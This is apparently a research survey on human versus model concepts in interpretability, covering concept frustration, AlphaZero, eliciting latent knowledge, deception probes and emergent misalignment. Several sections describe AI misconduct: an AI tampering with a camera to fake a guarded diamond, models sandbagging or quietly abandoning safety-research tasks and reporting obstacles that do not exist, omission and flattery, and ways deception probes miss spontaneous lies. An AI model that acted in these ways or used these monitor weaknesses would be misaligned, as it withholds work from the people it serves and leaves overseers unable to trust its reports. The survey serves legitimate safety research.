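All these comparisons start with a concept that someone has already found in a model. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) instead look for conflicts among the concepts in a human vocabulary as signs that another concept is missing.

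Their example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two distances, one to the North Pole and one to the South Pole. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But when the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances shrink. The traveller has no concept of depth, so the two familiar concepts no longer seem to fit together.

Depth goes with a shorter distance to each pole, so its relation to both distances is negative. Two things that are both opposed to a third would normally resemble each other, yet the two distances are opposed as well. Parisini and colleagues call such a trio frustrated, a term from the physics of magnets. In general, human concepts A and B and a model's feature X are frustrated if

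sign of (A with B) ≠ sign of (A with X) × (B with X)

Suppose the similarity is −0.6 between A and B, −0.5 between A and X, and −0.4 between B and X. The product of the last two is +0.20, which conflicts in sign with the −0.6, and the strength of the frustration is 0.20. For each pair of human concepts, the researchers search the SAE's features for the one that gives the strongest frustration.

The description of frustration as a contradiction is too strong, because three variables can all correlate at −0.3 in consistent data. The correlations conflict instead with a person's expectation that the third relation should follow from the other two.

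The choice of similarity measure turned out to be crucial. Comparing the angles between directions in activation space can be misleading, because many differences between directions have no effect on the task. For example, the directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) point almost opposite ways, with a cosine of −0.92. If only the first number affects the model's answer, they are equivalent for that task and should have a similarity of +1.

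Parisini and colleagues therefore weight each direction by its effect on a classifier's prediction. They replace the ordinary product of two directions q and d with

qᵀFd, where F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ

Here p is the probability the classifier gives to one of two answers, and g is the direction in which a small change to the activation changes the answer fastest. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 1/2, so borderline cases count most. The averaging is essential because if g pointed the same way for every input, every similarity would be +1 or −1 and no trio could be frustrated.

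They first simulated the traveller's problem. A classifier had to work out whether a buried treasure was within a certain distance, using signals that encoded its position. Over 50 simulations, the weighted measure showed more frustration on a round Earth than on a flat one (p = .005), but ordinary angles did not distinguish the two (p = .12).

The next experiment used 600 artificial data sets and a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates a few concepts chosen by people and then predicts the answer from those alone. Frustration made this model less accurate and distorted the relations among its concepts. An unrestricted classifier did equally well whether the hidden concept reinforced or opposed the known ones, so these problems came from the missing concept rather than a harder task.

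The researchers also tried two real tasks. The first was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, using positive sentiment, negative sentiment and intensity of language as concepts. Positive and negative sentiment were opposed, but both rose with intensity. The second was telling gulls from terns in photographs, using white upperparts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern. For each task, they trained one bottleneck model on the first two concepts and another on all three. Adding the third concept reduced the frustration between the first two.

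This evidence is modest. The p-value was .049 in both tasks, calculated from ten rounds of cross-validation that share most of their training data. More importantly, the researchers knew the third concept in advance and had chosen frustrated trios. The experiments show that the measure responds when someone removes a known concept, but they don't yet show that it can help anyone discover a new one.

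A clinician might expect scores for depression and mania to be opposed, but find that a model has a feature that rises with both. The feature could represent agitation, which occurs in both conditions, or long clinical notes. This mismatch would point the clinician to a feature worth investigating, but the clinician would still have to find out which of the two it represents.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

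Chess is a good place to look for concepts that improve on human ones because winning is an agreed standard. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, so its concepts cannot be copies of what people have written, as a language model's could be.

Some evidence suggests that strong chess networks move away from human concepts as they process a position. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could recover human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy from deeper layers. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. Another possible explanation is that the last layers have to produce a move and may no longer need to keep a description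 of the position.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) went further in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* and tried to teach people what AlphaZero had learned. They looked for directions in its activations that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. The published version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares searching for meaningful new concepts to finding a needle in a haystack.

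They then filtered the candidates for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and checked whether it chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To test novelty, they checked whether the concept was easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

Four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title of some kind, took part in the final stage. They first tried to solve some positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, and finally attempted new positions. All four did better after studying. Players this strong can't have had many easy improvements left to make.

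This is the clearest example so far of people learning a concept from a model's internals, though it involved only four players. Some of the gain might come from practice with unusually difficult positions. A comparison with players who studied unrelated AlphaZero moves would show how much. The experiment can't show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded concepts that another network failed to learn.

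It was reasonable to judge the grandmasters by AlphaZero's move because AlphaZero plays chess better than they do. Psychiatry has no outcome like checkmate that settles which classification is better. If a model sorted patients differently from psychiatrists, we couldn't assume that the psychiatrists should learn from it. The model would first have to predict something that supporters of both classifications agreed was important.

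### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, without a name for what they were learning. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and models need new words for each other's concepts. If a researcher finds a feature that roughly follows sentiment and labels it "sentiment", people will assume it matches their own concept. A label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind them that the model's concept may differ from theirs.

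Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary. For each word, they adjusted only the numbers that represent it until prompts that used the word produced the desired kind of response. One word controlled the length of answers and another made them more varied. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good response, and people could use it in a prompt to see what the model would produce.

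Only the third word concerns a concept that belongs to the model. The other two are used to teach the model something people already understand, so they are better evidence for control than for discovery. Hewitt and colleagues accept that someone can refer to a concept without understanding it. They hope people will be able to learn the new words if those words lie just beyond what people already know.

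One objection is that ordinary language is enough, because a long description can express anything a new word can. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people could also manage without the word "house", but would have to describe one every time and could never form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Another objection is that models and people will converge as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues answer that models which surpass people will probably become harder to follow, and cite a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that they think people still do not understand. This answer overstates the case, because many people can follow a proof they could never have found. The evidence on whether models converge with each other is mixed, and whether they converge with people is a separate question.

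New names carry a different risk in psychiatry. If the clinic began to call the model's 200 patients "type M", doctors could start to treat type M as an established condition, which could set off the kind of looping that Hacking described. New names encourage caution, as Hewitt and colleagues intend, only if people remember that the names are provisional.

### Concepts that may resist translation

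Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an alien concept as one that a model uses in its computation but that people cannot understand, even with effort and a good explanation. AlphaZero's teachable concepts were new to chess grandmasters but not alien, because the grandmasters could learn them.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes that there may be stronger cases, in which language models use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. It calls these distinctions xeno-representations. One example is the point halfway between a model's representation of love and its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. People have no concept of what lies between the two, but a model's activation space contains such a point. The paper acknowledges that the point matters only if the model uses it systematically.

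They support the possibility with a counting argument. A description is a finite string of symbols, and an endless numbered list could hold all such strings. If activations can take any value on a continuous scale, no such list could hold all the possible sets of activations, so some sets must have no description. In a real computer the number of activations is finite, but N possible states still form 2^N sets. Ten states form 1,024 sets, and twenty form more than a million.

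The mathematics is correct, but it gives almost no reason to expect alien concepts. Room temperature also varies continuously, so there are sets of temperatures that nobody could describe, but this doesn't make thermometers hard to understand. Nearly all of these sets are arbitrary. Pierucci and colleagues agree that most do not count as representations and that whether models use any indescribable ones is an empirical question.

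Their observation about methods is more persuasive. A probe requires human labels, and researchers often judge an SAE by whether people can name its features. If interpretability has mostly found familiar concepts, this may be because its tools are designed to find them.

They suggest starting with the model instead. A candidate representation must first recur reliably across many prompts. Changing it must then have specific, repeatable effects on the model's behaviour, compared with equally large changes in random directions. Finally, attempts to describe it must keep failing or disagreeing even though the representation is stable. A researcher could then locate a representation and predict its effects without knowing what it meant.

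The last condition is the weakest, because a researcher who can't describe something may have missed the right description. The "b" feature in Gemma would look like a confused mixture to someone who considered only first letters, but it is much less puzzling if they also consider letters near the start. A single SAE feature may also be an arbitrary slice of a curve, with no meaning of its own. Researchers would have to rule out both possibilities before calling anything alien.

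*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) shows that several translations between two sets of concepts can all preserve a model's answers, including some that reverse the meanings. For instance, if the task is only to say whether two digits are the same, someone could swap 0 and 1 throughout and never get a wrong answer. Only a task where the swap changes the answer, such as addition, would reveal the mistake.

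The optimistic reply is a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people with plenty of time, good explanations, and aids such as notebooks and computers could understand everything important to the behaviour of a broad class of intelligent systems. In its weak form, they could understand most of it. The conjecture draws on an analogy with computing, where any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory.

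The analogy has a gap, because a person can simulate a system without understanding it. With enough paper, someone could work through every multiplication in a neural network by hand and still have no idea why it gave its answer. The optimist therefore needs a separate argument that understanding is universal too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not offer one. They present the principle as something interpretability has to assume, and leave its exact statement and any proof to others.

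The optimist can also point out that people easily combine familiar concepts into new ones, and have learned ideas, such as curved space and quantum spin, that would have been unintelligible to anyone a few centuries ago. This is decent evidence that the limits of today's vocabulary are not permanent. It can't rule out concepts that people will never learn, because nobody could give an example of one and explain what it meant.

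In practice, the difficulty of translating a feature into human terms may matter more than whether translation is possible in principle. Researchers could measure this difficulty by teaching people about a feature, then asking them to predict which new texts will activate it and how strengthening it will change the model's answers. If a ten-minute lesson is enough, the feature is just unfamiliar. A feature that takes specialists three months to learn is still not alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, but it would be of little help to someone who has to check a model's answers as they appear.

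## What goes wrong when oversight uses human categories that a model does not share?

People who supervise AI systems rarely have time to learn a model's own concepts. They ask questions in human terms, such as whether a statement is honest or a plan is safe, and rely on a tool to derive the answers from the model's internal state. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how such a tool could pass every test people can set and still give wrong answers when accuracy matters most.

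### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor receives video from a camera and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out the plan whose predicted video people like best. But a plan that ends with the diamond gone and a picture of it in front of the lens also produces a reassuring video.

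To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine adding a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answers. Two very different reporters could do equally well in that training:

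- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into human ones. Suppose the predictor records what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" or "out of the country". The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and looks up which of these places contains them.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that belief.

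The two reporters give the same answers on training cases that people judge correctly. They differ only when the video would fool a person. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, and the simulator reports that it is safe.

Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for cases where the predictor reasons with a well-defined set of variables and the main challenge is finding out how those variables correspond to ours. ARC, the research centre that published their report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

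Preferring the simpler reporter may not select the translator over the simulator. A translator needs only definitions of the concepts in question, while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor tracks every atom, defining "a diamond in the room" in its terms may take more space than describing a person. Preferring the faster reporter seems more promising, because a translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. This could still fail if the training questions are so easy that the simulator also answers them quickly.

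Christiano and colleagues worry more about a messy mismatch, in which the model's variables would not look like abstractions to people at all, than about a tidy one, such as a model that represents atoms where people think of objects.

Some people doubt that examples alone could be enough. In an Alignment Forum discussion, *implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant supposes that a reporter could learn the correspondence from a narrow set of factual answers, and that this requires understanding human values. The participant then asks where the information about values would have come from. Another replies that it came from assuming that a true boundary exists. This reply seems right for "Is the diamond in the room?", where nearly everyone draws the boundary in the same place. It is much less convincing for "Is this answer misleading?", because people draw that boundary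 partly to suit their purposes, as doctors do with hypertension.

### A probe as a diagnosis

A probe is the closest thing to a reporter in everyday use, and it will return a score for any label. An activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, so a linear classifier can almost always separate a few hundred passages perfectly, even if someone labelled them by tossing a coin. Testing the probe on new passages shows when this has happened.

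Testing a probe on new passages does not expose a subtler error, in which the researcher's label joins two things that are separate in the model. Suppose that honest answers have the activation (0, 0), lies have (2, 0) and flattery has (0, 2). A probe trained on lies and honest answers learns to use only the first number, so it classifies all flattery as honest. A probe trained on all three can add the two numbers and call anything above 1 deceptive. It will classify every new lie and every new piece of flattery correctly, although the model has nothing that corresponds to deception in general.

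A diagnosis can work the same way, since clinicians may apply a checklist consistently to patients who share almost no symptoms. In both cases, good performance on familiar examples is weak evidence that members of the category share anything beyond the label. Testing on a kind of case absent from training provides stronger evidence.

### What deception probes detect

"Deception" is a good label to test because it covers so much: false statements, omissions, telling people what they want to hear and, on some definitions, playing a part. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on plain factual statements, each preceded by an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe detected concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance with an AUC above 0.96, where guessing gives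 0.5.

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and it averaged only 0.689 across ten collections of answers. On deliberate underperformance it scored 0.518. In one collection, where models were pressured to contradict facts they knew, it scored 0.374, so it usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive than the dishonest ones.

They then trained probes with instructions about particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The best single probe averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each collection raised the average to 0.797, though this figure is somewhat inflated because they picked the probes after seeing the results. Probes trained and tested on examples from the same collection scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections. So the activations nearly always contained the information,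 but no single probe could extract it in every collection.

Role-play causes problems of measurement and definition. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. Half came from the ordinary assistant, and half from the same model playing someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most earlier probes separated true answers from false ones well, but they could have done so by detecting the role in the instructions. The researchers therefore placed both true and false answers after the same role-playing instructions.

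They also built a test in which the right answer breaks a rule. The model must answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the probe has to compare "(13)" with "[11]". These are the scores of four probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same role-playing instructions | Right answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
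| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies in the same conversation | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts, some with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column suggests that the earlier probes had largely learned to detect disobedience. In their training data, lying and breaking the assistant's usual rules went together, so the probes didn't have to distinguish them. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the fourth probe on data that included cases where obedience and truth conflict, so its perfect score is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on roles absent from that data is more impressive. There are probably other confusions that haven't been found yet. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the team's special tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the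 same role-playing instructions.

Researchers disagree about whether a model playing a flat-earther is being deceptive. Von Klinski and colleagues count its false statements as lies, because users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. Natarajan and colleagues think that AI companies would prefer probes that ignore harmless role-play. A probe that flags the role-play is therefore correct under the first definition but raises a false alarm under the second. More data about the model can't settle which definition to use, just as brain scans couldn't settle how many symptoms a diagnosis should require.

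Flattery is the clearest case of a probe missing part of what its label covers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked a model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a note from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They collected the cases in which the model changed its answer to agree. Probes trained on five other kinds of truth, including facts, logic and ethics, worked well on one another's examples but scored only about 0.55 on these cases.

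But a probe trained on all the kinds of truth together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions at every level of generality, some common to many kinds of truth and some specific to one. So a probe's failure to transfer from one kind of truth to another doesn't prove that the model has no general truth direction.

But a general direction may also be a sum, like the one in the toy example. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility because of an experiment in which they altered a smaller model's activations. Pushing the activations along most of the specific directions made the model slightly more confident in correct answers to factual questions, while pushing them along the general direction made it slightly less confident. The effects were small, and a test of factual knowledge may favour directions learned from facts. Still, if the general direction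 detects every kind of lie but controls none of them, it looks more like a sum than a cause of lying.

Omission is harder to study because the model says nothing false. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared cases where Llama 3.1 70B deceived when instructed to with cases where the scenario only gave it a reason to. A probe trained on the instructed cases was tested on whether it could distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty in the spontaneous ones. It correctly identified 99.5% of the honest answers, but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. Training on spontaneous cases and testing on instructed ones gave at least 92% correct for each type.

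This is a problem for anyone building a monitor, because instructed lies are easy to produce in bulk, but the monitor has to find spontaneous ones. However, the result comes from one model, and a probe that only had to separate deceptive answers from honest ones transferred much better, with 89% balanced accuracy.

Omissions may also be a large share of the deception that matters. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) sorted 4,000 lies told by AI customer-service agents and found omission in 88% of those about security deposits and 86% of those about vehicle recalls. A probe trained on false statements about whales and capital cities seems poorly suited to detecting omissions.

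### Whether "misaligned" names one thing

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further) only on insecure computer code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It looks like a syndrome because a narrow cause produces many symptoms at once, and several groups looked for what produced them.

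*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main findings from 2025. Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. The resulting direction was nearly the same for models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find "misaligned persona" features that could strengthen or weaken misaligned behaviour. Chen and colleagues obtained "persona vectors" by comparing a model's activations under evil and kind instructions, and found that narrow fine-tuning moved models along these vectors.

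Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later added to this case in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They strengthened single features in aligned models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned a small model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked its attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how far each pushed activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three versions. Restoring the original output of each version's top five heads cut misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the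 medical version, 51% to 13% in the financial version and 42% to 11% in the sports version. Replacing random heads had much less effect. However, the test used only nine prompts.

All three datasets contain bad advice in the same question-and-answer format, and Li and colleagues found that the agreement depends heavily on that format. The directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. When they rewrote the medical advice as computer code, keeping its content, the new direction had a similarity of only 0.46 to the original one. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model *more* misaligned.

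They suggest that misalignment spreads to questions that resemble the training data. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the further a question was from the training data in the original model's activations, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. They report the layer where the relation was strongest, which inflates the figure, although the relation also appeared at many other layers. If they are right, a model trained on bad medical advice has learned to answer badly when a question resembles a request for advice, rather than acquiring an evil character that shows everywhere.

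Models with similar overall rates of misalignment can also have different problems. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours in each, including deception, discrimination and flattery. The eight questions used in most earlier studies predicted the average change well (correlation 0.84). But of 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. The questions were especially poor at predicting deception. The overall misalignment rate resembles the p factor, which measures how ill someone is overall without identifying their particular problems.

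A model's harmful behaviour can also differ from how it describes itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) gave fine-tuned models descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which they resembled. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned one at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice never did, although the legal and security models were about as harmful as the others. A supervisor who relied on self-description would have judged them aligned. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were almost at right angles.

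Some of the disagreement may come from using one name for several phenomena. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found nearly unrelated directions in different datasets, but its models became misaligned through aligned training data, which may work differently from bad advice. Some also comes from poorly controlled data. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after very few good examples until the researchers controlled for answer length.

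Related kinds of training probably produce related kinds of misalignment, with one direction covering a family of them but not everything labelled misalignment. This affects what a developer can safely do with a direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues tried penalising a trait's direction during training, the model learned the trait along other directions. However, the paper's own, stricter removal method remained effective through a second pass over the training data.

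### Giving models human questionnaires

A personality or depression questionnaire applies human categories to a model more directly, because researchers take the model's answers at face value. The scores are meaningful only if answers to the items correlate in models for the same reasons they do in people. Sühr and colleagues found in 2024 that models' answers don't reproduce the factor structure found in human samples.

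Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, asked what structure the answers have instead. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and reduced each questionnaire to one score. The first component explained 47.1% of the variation in these scores, and the second explained only 12%. The first component correlated at 0.93 or more with measures as different as empathy, mindfulness and trouble controlling emotions.

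The component seems to partly reflect how readily a model claims to have experiences. Items about feelings and inner life tended to be associated with high scores on the component, and socially desirable items with low scores. Models disagreed most about such items when the instructions didn't specify who was answering, and less when they were asked to answer as a typical human. A model's score on the items where disagreement fell most correlated at 0.86 with its score on the component.

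So if one model agrees with "I often feel sad" and another doesn't, the main difference may be whether the developer trained the model to deny having feelings. Plisiecki and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis, although models from the same company often scored very differently. Their interpretation is also incomplete, since six human-rated properties of the items explained only 22% of the variation in how strongly items were tied to the component. Keeping just one score per questionnaire also discarded whatever else each questionnaire measured, which may have made the component look more dominant than it is.

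The answers are still very consistent. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires to nine models five times each in Chinese and in English, and could identify a model from its pattern of answers. They got no usable answer to 13% of items. Missing answers were concentrated in traits such as extraversion, where they reached 36% on one scale, while items about dominating others or causing harm almost always got an answer. Here again, reliability doesn't establish validity, because a model can have a distinctive profile that recurs on retesting even if the questionnaire doesn't measure extraversion.

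### Refusal, dishonesty or poor work

A model's behaviour can be hard to categorise even when it is fairly clear. Suppose a model completes fewer coding tasks described as safety research than equally difficult tasks described as ordinary product work. Sometimes it gives up without saying so, and sometimes it reports an obstacle that doesn't exist. In its written reasoning, it often expresses ethical doubts about the research.

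Lack of skill is a poor explanation because the tasks are equally difficult. Refusal fits the ethical doubts better, and an open refusal might even be reasonable for some tasks, but someone who refuses normally says so. Dishonesty fits the invented obstacles, but it fits less well when the model stops trying and doesn't mention it.

The choice of label affects what the developer does next. If the model is refusing, the developer might make it easier to decline openly. If it is being dishonest, the developer should train against false accounts of progress. It would be safer to record separately whether the model could have done the task, whether it said anything false, what it left out, and what reasons it gave. Some poor results might then turn out to be hidden refusals and others ordinary failures.

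### Shared words and shared categories

Optimists argue that models trained on human writing will mostly learn human categories. As evidence, they can cite the villains in the training text and a lie detector that was trained on simple facts and also worked in a test involving medieval physicians. If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is correct, the structure of the world leads models and people towards the same concepts. Christiano and colleagues accept that language models may mostly use human concepts.

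They also think models may do some of their thinking in quite alien ways, and may do more of it that way as models surpass people. Later training may already be splitting some human categories. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on other kinds of truth detected flattery with a score of 0.74 in the original version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 after it was trained to be a chat assistant.

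The optimistic argument also has a gap. A model that has read everything people write about deception will be very good at predicting what people would *call* deceptive, which is the skill the human simulator needs. Shared vocabulary could therefore make a bad reporter harder to spot, because its answers would sound right.

Several observations would help to decide between the two positions:

| Test | Expected if the model shares the category | Expected if it does not |
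|---|---|---|
| Try a probe on a kind of deception left out of its training | It works, once disobedience and similar confusions are removed | It needs examples of each new kind |
| Weaken the direction common to all kinds | All kinds become rarer | Only some change, or none |
| Continue training the model on tasks with no human text | The old probe keeps working | The probe fails while the deception continues |
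| Ask about cases where people were fooled but the truth is on record | The reporter gives the truth | The reporter repeats the mistake |

The last test comes closest to the diamond problem, and researchers could run it in a simulated vault where the computer records the diamond's true position. Even if the reporter failed, the predictor might represent the diamond much as people do, and the reporter might have learned to imitate people only because people supplied its labels. To check, researchers could train a second reporter on the recorded positions. If a simple probe then finds the diamond, the predictor had a usable equivalent of the human concept, and the labels caused the failure. If only a large network trained on many examples can find it, the translation itself is difficult, and more careful human labelling would not have been enough.
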